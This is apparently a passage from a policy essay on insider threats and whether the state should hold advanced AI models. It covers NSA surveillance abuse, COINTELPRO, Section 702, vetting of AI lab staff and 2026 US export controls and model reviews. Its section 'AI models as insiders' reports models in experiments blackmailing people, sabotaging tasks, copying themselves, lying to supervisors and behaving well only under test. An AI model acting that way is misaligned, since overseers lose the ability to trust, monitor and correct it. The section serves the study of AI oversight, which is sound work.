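Courts, inspectors general and congressional committees have examined the NSA's and CIA's failures in some detail, though much of what they wrote is still secret. No similar body has published an investigation of insider access at a leading AI lab. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft of model weights may mean that the labs have protected them well, that few people have tried to steal them, or that thefts have gone unnoticed.

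Labs also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a breach. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology. Executives told employees and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they did not think the hacker worked for a foreign government. A comparison based only on published failures would therefore favour the labs, regardless of how secure they are.

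## Officials who misused what the state held

Snowden, Martin and Schulte copied secrets or carried them away. Other insiders used the state's systems in place for their own purposes, which is closer to what critics fear if the government takes custody of AI models. Some acted alone and hid the misuse from their employers, while others had their superiors' approval and hid it from the public. A clearance is an employer's judgement of an employee, so it offers little protection when the employer wants the abuse.

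### NSA staff who spied on people they knew

In August 2013, after press reports that NSA staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the agency's inspector general for details (River Cities' Reader, 2013). The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied two weeks later with a list of 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003.

At least seven of the twelve had spied on a current or former partner. One woman collected her husband's calls after finding a foreign number in his phone. A man posted abroad targeted the phones of nine women over about five years and listened to their conversations. A serviceman looked up six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day with access, and said he wanted to practise. Another searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language.

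| How the misuse came to light | Cases | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person admitted it or took a polygraph test | 5 | Four left before any discipline, and one got a reprimand and a ten-day suspension |
| Reviewers checked the system's logs | 4 | Two were demoted and put on half pay, one was reprimanded and one lost access |
| The NSA's compliance office reported it | 1 | Resigned before dismissal |
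| A woman who suspected that he was listening to her calls told a colleague | 1 | Resigned before any discipline |
| The letter does not explain | 1 | Resigned before any discipline |

Reviewers who read the logs found misuse quickly, in one case after four days and in the others within the same year. Confessions could take much longer. One man admitted in 2011, with a polygraph test approaching, that he had looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004. The system had blocked him from searching his own home number because it belonged to an American, but it returned his girlfriend's records because she was a foreigner. Five of the twelve cases came to light only because of something the culprit said, so there were probably others that nobody heard about.

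The punishments were light. Officials referred at least six cases to the Justice Department. It declined to prosecute one, and the inspector general reported no prosecutions in the others. Seven people retired or resigned before the agency could discipline them.

All of these people misused access the government had given them, though none was after political power, and twelve cases in a decade is a small number for an agency with tens of thousands of staff. As in Teixeira's case, automated record searches would hardly have helped. Frequent log reviews would have helped. An AI lab could have someone outside the team check what its staff ask an unreleased model to do.

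### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 10,000 people who might have been exposed took antibiotics, and one postal sorting centre stayed shut until 2005.

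The FBI focused much of its early attention on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Its interest in him became widely known in August 2002. Investigators later ruled him out, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

By 2007 genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask, RMR-1029, at the same laboratory. Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had created and maintained its contents. Investigators checked the other people who could have reached the flask and concluded that Ivins had posted the letters alone. They pointed to his unusual hours in the laboratory just before each posting, and argued that his life's work had seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. In July 2008, knowing that he might be charged, he took a fatal overdose.

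The case never went to trial. *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011) reports that Ivins maintained his innocence until he died. The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its methods. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the council's committee found that the spores in the letters shared several genetic features with those in the flask, which was consistent with the FBI's account. But investigators had not fully explored whether the similarities could have arisen separately, and their data did not rule out other sources. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not see classified evidence and took no position on anyone's guilt.

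ProPublica's *Secret Reports* adds another reason to doubt the FBI's conclusion, since security at the laboratory was patchy and many people had access to anthrax. The conclusion may well be right, but the case against Ivins is circumstantial. Even if he was innocent, the culprit was probably an insider or had help from one. The letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to Fort Detrick. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it.

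No check caught this misuse before people died. A panel of nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, later examined why the Army had trusted Ivins. The Associated Press' *Panel* reports their view that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if anyone had known about it. He left it off his annual medical forms. He did give investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen before the Army hired him in 1980, and he signed waivers for his records, but nobody interviewed her or asked for the files. Colleagues saw him deteriorate in his last months at the laboratory and didn't report it.

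The Army granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004, while the FBI was still looking for the person who had sent the anthrax letters. The panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the investigation, so the panel's view of Ivins's guilt adds little independent evidence. The panel's criticism of the vetting is more useful, because the people vetting him ignored the warnings whether or not he was guilty.

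But stricter screening has drawbacks. Most people with a psychiatric history never hurt anybody, and scientists who expect to lose their jobs over their history may avoid treatment or lie about it on the form, as Ivins did.

President Bush ordered a review of laboratory security in January 2009, and in July 2010 President Obama ordered new standards for people who handle dangerous germs and toxins, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2012), requires laboratories to assess staff before giving them access to the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and to monitor them afterwards. It applies to universities and companies as well as the Army and, like the port workers' identity card, requires vetting but not state custody.

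### COINTELPRO

In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), a secret effort to disrupt the American Communist Party. It did so partly because Supreme Court rulings had made Communists hard to prosecute. The Bureau extended the programme to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black organisations, and the student and antiwar movements that it called the New Left.

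The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), part of a Senate investigation led by Frank Church, reports that the FBI had approved 2,370 separate actions by 1971. Some were silly, such as mailing magazine articles to college administrators, but others could ruin lives. Agents wrote anonymous letters accusing people of adultery to break up their marriages, and tried to get others fired. They also falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. An FBI section chief told investigators "it just happened that way" when they asked whether luck or planning explained why nobody had been killed as a result.

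The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King was the most notorious case. Agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with a note. He and his advisers took the note as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), officials admitted that King was non-violent but feared that he might abandon non-violence.

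FBI officials could do all of this without evading the Bureau's controls. Agents sent proposals to headquarters, where supervisors weighed the harm to the target against what they called the greater good. The Bureau put nearly everything in writing. The Church Committee compared it to a "smoothly functioning military structure" and said its efficiency was dangerous when officials used it for the wrong ends. Officials ran COINTELPRO on a need-to-know basis, so a rule designed to protect secrets from spies also hid the abuse from people who might have objected.

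The FBI produced records showing that several attorneys general, and the Cabinet in 1958, had received hints of its programmes against the Communists or the Klan. It had not told them about the most harmful methods, and there is no record that any of them asked for more. One former attorney general said he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another said he could not have stopped it.

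Presidents also used the FBI for politics. The Church Committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had permitted this, and some had encouraged it. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Under Kennedy, the FBI tapped the phones of a congressional staff member and a Washington law firm. Johnson asked the FBI to check the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964, and received reports, drawn from electronic surveillance, on political activity at his own party's convention. Nixon's wiretaps produced information about a Supreme Court justice.

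These requests come closest to the power grab that people fear. A president was using a secret state capability to learn his rivals' plans, and the officials who did the work were acting as he wanted.

The FBI's larger programmes did little for security. Between 1960 and 1974, the FBI opened more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives. Nobody was prosecuted in those years under the laws against plotting to overthrow the government, the main legal basis for the investigations. The official who coordinated a 1970 plan to expand domestic spying told the committee how the targets could widen from "the kid with a bomb" to the kid with a picket sign, and then to the kid with an opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

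These abuses began to come out in March 1971, when activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files to newspapers. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the formal programmes the following month. The Justice Department did not investigate until 1974, and its investigators agreed to work from summaries the FBI had written. In December that year the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) describes this exposé as the prelude to the Church Committee, which the Senate created a month later.

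The committee found abuses well beyond the FBI. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over 20 years. The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams from three companies under a secret arrangement that began in 1947 and lasted until 1975. This is relevant to AI because the cables were in private custody. The companies owned them, and the state still got what it wanted without a warrant or a takeover.

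According to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021), the committee published its findings at length even though President Ford wanted to release only a summary. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976. Two years later, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required approval from a special court for national security wiretaps inside the United States.

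Few individuals were punished. In 1980 a jury convicted two former senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of authorising illegal break-ins in the early 1970s. President Reagan pardoned both the next year, saying they had acted in good faith for the security of the country.

### The FBI's searches under Section 702

The court that Congress created in 1978 later found a different kind of abuse at the FBI. Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The government also ends up with messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff can search part of the data using an American's name or email address, but only if the search is reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

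They often ignored that condition. An April 2022 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which the government published a year later, described more than 278,000 improper searches of Section 702 and related data. Staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, although only eight of the identifiers used had adequate ties to foreign influence. In 2022 an FBI employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the Bureau about a police chief.

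No president or FBI director is known to have ordered these searches, so they were not directed misuse like COINTELPRO. Many of the people responsible seem to have misunderstood the standard. But the FBI's leaders tolerated a system that made mistakes easy. Until 2021, some FBI databases included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out. The court complained about improper searches in 2018, but they continued for years.

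Justice Department lawyers who reviewed samples of the searches found most of the problem and reported it to the court. The FBI then changed the default setting, made staff give a written reason and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2023 the court found that compliance had improved, and in 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American.

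The number of searches fell sharply as well:

| Year | FBI searches using Americans' details, by official count |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3 million |
| 2022 | About 119,000 |
| 2023 | About 57,000 |
| 2024 | About 5,500 |

These figures include proper searches as well as improper ones, so they don't measure abuse directly. Well over half of the 2021 total came from one investigation into attempts to hack American infrastructure. The count may also have missed some searches. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a filtering tool that had let FBI staff find particular people's messages without recording a search. Even so, he found that the widespread improper searching had stopped. The fall in the figures is also too large for a change in counting to explain all of it.

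### What screening can and can't catch

Clearance investigators look for people who might break the rules for reasons of their own. That describes Ivins, if the FBI was right about him, and the NSA staff who spied on their partners. Screening failed in those cases, but it could have worked better if someone had telephoned Ivins's psychiatrist, for example. Polygraph tests produced several of the NSA confessions. Losing a clearance is also a serious punishment for someone whose job depends on it.

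An agent who posts an anonymous letter because headquarters has approved it may be sober, solvent and patriotic, and do well under all thirteen headings of the current screening guidelines. Screening may even favour such people, since it rewards those who follow instructions and keep secrets. An agent who refused to post the letter, or who took the file to a newspaper, would have been far more likely to lose his access. A man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years told the Church Committee that he had never heard anyone there, himself included, ask whether what they were doing was legal.

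Vetting also gave officials a reason to collect more information. The FBI opened files on thousands of students, and the former head of its intelligence work explained that the information could be used if the students ever applied for a government job. A clearance system for AI researchers would need similar files, and officials could consult them for other reasons.

A president who orders the abuse is exempt from screening. His subordinates are not exempt, but their own agency would have to judge their allegiance, and until someone gives an unlawful order, an official who would obey it looks much the same as one who would refuse.

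### Exposure by courts, Congress and the press

Supporters of state custody can reply that these abuses are public because the American state investigates itself. A senator wrote to the NSA and got a detailed answer in 15 days. A Senate committee read more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and questioned the officials who had written them. Judges made the FBI account for its searches. No AI lab has an inspector general whom Congress can question, and no comparable body would oversee a chief executive who used an unreleased model to spy on a rival.

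This is a good reply, particularly about Section 702. COINTELPRO lasted 15 years and the NSA's telegram programme lasted 28, whereas the Justice Department and the court found the improper searches within a few years and greatly reduced them. Congress had created the court in response to the earlier scandals. Officials who want custody of AI models could fairly ask to be judged by the reformed system rather than by Hoover's FBI.

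Those institutions had a weaker record before 1975. Attorneys general and members of Congress had hints of what the FBI was doing and did nothing. The Church Committee found that many of the abuses ended only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. The first real exposure of COINTELPRO came from burglars who stole the evidence. The reply also depends on today's inspectors general and courts still being strong enough to do the same work.

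Companies also face more scrutiny than the reply acknowledges. Prosecutors can search a lab's offices, regulators can demand its records, and former employees can sue it, and none of these people works for the chief executive. But nobody is required to look until there is some sign of trouble. Congress could close much of that gap without transferring the models to the government, by requiring labs to log how staff use their most capable models and to let outside inspectors read the logs.

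All these corrections came after the harm, and they worked because the people responsible still had to answer to someone. Hoover was powerful enough to intimidate his nominal superiors, but he could not stop a newspaper from printing stolen files. The Senate could reconstruct the history of COINTELPRO because hundreds of agents had taken part and left written records. An AI system doing the agents' work could keep a better record than the FBI did, but only if the official in charge couldn't turn off its record-keeping.

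## Vetting AI lab staff and limiting foreign employees' access

The US government does not require a security clearance for work on a commercial AI model. In June 2026 it offered labs voluntary help with vetting their employees, and no results have become public. A week after the offer, it ordered one lab to keep its most advanced models away from all foreigners, including the lab's own foreign employees, and the order took effect the same day.

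### The offer to help with vetting

President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. In section 4(c), he told the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. Officials may share intelligence about threats, test defences with the labs and help secure data centres. They may also assist with "personnel vetting", a phrase the memorandum doesn't explain.

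The agencies must develop partnerships with companies, but these need not include vetting, and a company can decline to take part. A lab that accepts keeps its models and still decides whom to employ. Trump did not specify which employees officials would check, what standard they would apply or whether the employer would have to follow their advice. He also provided no way to appeal, and the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

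The agencies' 120-day deadline passed on 3 October, and none appears to have announced a vetting arrangement with a lab by then. Such arrangements may exist in secret, since intelligence agencies rarely publish how they check people. In that case, an engineer might not know that the government had looked into her past, or that its advice was the reason she didn't get a job.

According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, AI and chip companies are also hiring former intelligence officers, mostly for $200,000 to $500,000 a year, to spot employees who steal secrets and outsiders who try to recruit or blackmail staff. OpenAI has a former NSA director on its board, and a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic. These people know how foreign intelligence services work, but they can no longer search the government's files, so official help would still be useful.

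### When showing something to a colleague is an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods and technology that could also have military uses. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country under these regulations. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

If an Indian engineer on a work visa joins a chip company in California, the company needs any permission it would need to send a controlled design to India before it can show her that design. The rule normally exempts permanent residents, so it would stop applying to her if she got a green card.

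Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see what and how the employer will screen them. If a foreign employee's job requires controlled material, the employer applies for a licence for that person and keeps them off the work until the application is decided. Nationals of partner countries sometimes don't need a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. For weapons technology, which comes under stricter regulations, the official policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

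This system works poorly for AI because a model can produce controlled information on demand, whereas a company can record who opens a chip design file. An employee who tests what an unreleased model knows about chemical weapons might receive controlled information even if the model itself is uncontrolled. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log their staff's prompts and the models' outputs.

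Until June 2026, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Biden administration had written a rule covering model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The department had also said, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that people who use software over a network do not receive an export if they get no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that authority now.

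### The letter of 12 June

Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24-hour scramble that followed. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

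Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States.

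Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, at least at such short notice. Staying online would have risked a violation every time a foreigner logged in, so it switched the models off for customers worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access, as the order required. Some of those employees may well have been the people best able to fix the weakness that had alarmed the government.

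The two sides disagreed about how serious that weakness was. Lutnick's letter mentioned a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. The company said the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that rival models already on sale could find the same flaws. Administration officials said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. Six weeks later, according to Rasser, it was still unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims.

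Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff, who had been shut out for two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, explicitly including deemed exports, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them.

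The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave him some factual grounds, but found no precedent for applying that regulation to all foreign persons worldwide. On 18 June members of Congress sent him questions about this new use of export controls in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later a customer with employees in Canada sued. Lutnick dropped the controls within a week of the lawsuit, so a court may never decide whether he had the power to impose them.

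His claim was probably stronger for some employees than for customers, though the order did not distinguish between them. A customer receives answers to questions, while a researcher who handles the weights or the training code receives something much closer to what the deemed-export rule has always covered.

The order also contained no finding about any individual. As with the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, people lost access because of a group they belonged to. The order shut out a Canadian who worked on safeguards but not an American with large debts and a grudge. It may have been a reasonable emergency measure against foreign intelligence services, if the danger was as great as officials believed. But it was a crude control on insiders, and it let one cabinet member decide within about a day who could use a private company's product.

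### Proposals for checks at the labs

Ordinary clearances would take too long for many lab jobs. LawAI, a research institute, studied in 2025 how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. It found that a Secret clearance typically took several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence took six months to more than a year. The government's more recent averages of 57 and 82 days cover only the investigation.

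The clearance agency hopes AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants software to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them to a person. His claim of hours must refer to parts of the work, since whole investigations were still taking weeks when he made it.

Faster clearances would not help people who are ineligible. LawAI warns that the citizenship requirement excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in America. Rules on past drug use may deter others, especially around Silicon Valley. LawAI suggests looking back over a shorter period, granting waivers and making more use of temporary clearances.

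It also proposes a reserve corps of experts whom the government has cleared in advance. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a similar "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government. A lab engineer who joined would probably need a clearance even though her employer didn't require one. Some lab staff could then read classified warnings, and the government would have leverage over them that it lacks over their colleagues.

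Just Security would avoid clearances for most staff and match the checks to the harm each person could do:

| What the employee can reach | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of their skill at hacking or weapons design | A review of travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries |
| The raw weights, or the power to switch off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and standards adapted from the government's clearance guidelines |

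This makes sense because the few people in the bottom row could copy or secretly alter a model. But it would be of little use if a lab let most of its staff reach nearly everything. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices complained of wide internal access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Anyone who could open the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. A company with such wide access would have to limit it before vetting staff. *AI Security Priorities* calls for vetting designed for sensitive AI work, but the experts it consulted did not rank vetting among their top ten priorities.

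California law is another obstacle. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character must describe the inquiry to that person, get her written permission and let her ask for a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because investigators don't want to send their evidence to someone they suspect is a spy. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation.

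That would protect intelligence sources, but it could leave the employee with fewer rights than an applicant for a security clearance, who can usually get an explanation and appeal to a panel. An official who disliked a researcher's public statements could advise a lab against hiring her, and she would have no decision to challenge. Congress could require the government to record its reasons for such advice and let an independent reviewer read them before labs accept it.

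### Nationality or individual assessment

The June letter alarmed the industry partly because officials had considered a broader measure. Just Security cites a report in The Information that the administration had discussed barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, and that companies' objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. This is a second-hand account of private discussions, and it doesn't show how seriously anyone took the idea.

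The case for such a ban is better than its opponents sometimes admit. A foreign government can threaten an employee's parents, and the employee may cooperate even if investigators could find no flaw in his character. American investigators also can't reliably check a life spent in China. A rule based on passports is cheap and quick to apply, and a spy can't talk his way past it. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a foreign employee can do harm without stealing a model, because a company's plans and partners are valuable too.

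A criminal case gives her argument some support. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

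A citizens-only rule would have kept him out of the company's secret work, but the export rule probably would not have, because he was a permanent resident. If the allegation is true, an investigator who looked at his contacts might have noticed the Saudi royal, provided the two were already in touch.

But many of the worst insiders have been citizens. Three of the four atomic spies at the wartime sites were American, as were Snowden, Martin, Schulte and Teixeira. These cases show how much damage citizens can do even in programmes that exclude most foreigners. Because of that exclusion, they aren't evidence that Americans are as likely to spy as anyone else. A citizenship rule also does nothing to stop an American executive or official who wants to use a model to gain power.

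The main drawback of excluding foreign employees would be lost talent. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that in 2023 about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would affect a smaller share, because that figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Labs don't publish the nationality of their staff, so outsiders don't know how many people it would affect.

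But the people most affected would be among the hardest to replace. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 per cent earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. The Chinese government runs programmes to recruit scientists from abroad, so researchers whom American labs turned away could end up working for China, the country the ban was meant to hold back.

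Assessing people individually is slower than a general ban and will sometimes fail, and it may be guesswork when investigators cannot check someone's history. A lab could reasonably keep such a person away from raw weights but let them work on almost everything else. Just Security favours roughly this arrangement, and it seems better than a general ban unless labs cannot separate the weights from the rest of their work, in which case cleared citizens would also have far too much access.

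### China's limits on travel

American rules restrict whom a lab may let in, while China has tried to limit its own AI experts' travel. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials worried that travellers would reveal information about Chinese progress, or that the Americans would detain someone as a bargaining chip. They did not ban travel outright, but people who went were supposed to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met.

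Soon afterwards The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

These reports rely mainly on unnamed sources and describe three things: official advice, an employer's rule and a ban on two named people. Together they make it likely that China restricts some AI workers, but they don't show how many or on what terms.

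Travel limits protect what researchers know, which locked data centres can't. They also make it harder for foreign companies to hire Chinese researchers, and the Manus case seems to have been more about keeping a company than guarding secrets. Travel limits do little to stop an insider from sending weights over a network, and nothing to stop an official in China from misusing a model.

Passport controls also give considerable power to whoever holds the passport. A manager can use them to stop a valuable engineer from taking a job abroad, and an official can put pressure on a founder who wants to sell his company to foreigners. An employee who thinks the rule is being abused would have to complain to the same authorities that benefit from it. An American engineer who loses her access can at least resign, leave the country and talk about anything that isn't secret. Aschenbrenner's plan to give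 project researchers less freedom to leave would remove part of that protection.

### AI models as insiders

The engineer arrested at OpenAI allegedly got some of his information by asking an AI tool. An AI assistant that can read all of a company's documents weakens the need-to-know rule, because it may tell an employee secrets that no colleague would. It could also misuse its access without anyone asking it to.

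Pistillo and colleagues propose that the US government treat AI models as insiders. They report that more than 1.3 million people have used the War Department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, and that agents built on it may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. In experiments, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves. Some have also lied to the people supervising them or secretly given themselves more access.

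Researchers designed many of those experiments to provoke bad behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may not act the same way in ordinary use. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were real systems, and no employee had told them to attack.

The proposal adapts rules for people to AI models. Agencies would test each model in conditions like those of its intended use before giving it access, then monitor it continuously and block harmful actions. They would decide in advance what behaviour disqualifies a model and withdraw its permissions if it behaved that way.

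Background checks on staff can't establish whether a model is trustworthy. A model has no debts, friends or past to investigate, and no career to lose. Testing is the nearest substitute, but a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well until it is deployed. Colleagues may notice a disloyal employee, but agencies run many copies of the same model, and a hidden fault is present in every copy, including any used to monitor the others.

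Vetting the people who train and monitor the model is still worthwhile, because one of them could train it to obey him or could ignore alerts that it is misbehaving.

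## The classified US review of frontier models in 2026

On 2 June 2026, three days before he offered labs help with vetting their employees, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government review of the labs' most capable models. Officials can examine a model before the lab releases it to anyone else. Labs can decline to take part, but secret tests decide which models qualify, and by early December the government appears to have published nothing about how the review works beyond the order itself. Critics of state control say classification weakens public oversight. The review is a good test of that claim because a government office had been publishing some of its findings about AI models until June.

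### What the order created

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, is mostly about hacking. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can do advanced cyber work. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can submit it for review.

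The NSA's director makes the determination. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, but none of them has a veto. The wording is unclear on whether he sets the threshold, rules on individual models or does both. The word "classified" describes only the benchmarking process, though Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* and RUSI treat the threshold as secret too.

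The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get early access mainly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Trump set no limit on the partners' head start over the public, so it could last months. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14.

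This part of the order does not authorise a licence or a permit, so a lab could legally skip the review. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter. RUSI called this a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

The drafters considered that officials might misuse a model. Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and "insider-risk", and to rules on how officials may use what they receive. The order leaves the details of those rules to the framework, which the White House has not published.

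### The halt to published evaluations

Until June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, was the government's main tester of AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. It had completed more than 40 evaluations and was still growing in May, when Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported its new testing agreements with companies.

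A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's part in the review and accepted that the models raised real security problems. But he asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because its public reports on the Chinese lab DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He apparently had to learn from the press that CAISI had stopped reporting to the public, since his letter cites the newspaper story as its source.

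The pause outlasted the framework's August deadline. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the office was still not publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more money and attention, but critics fear that the White House could tone down its findings to please the industry.

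The public lost less than the figure of 40 evaluations suggests, because CAISI had never published them all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), earlier agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency either. CAISI might have published less anyway, since it had lost two directors within months and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But it still published a study of a DeepSeek model on 1 May, during that turmoil, so the reported instruction more likely explains why it stopped publishing.

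### The framework that the White House kept private

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

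The order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. In a brief explanation, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Defenders of the decision also cited national security and said the document was still changing (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

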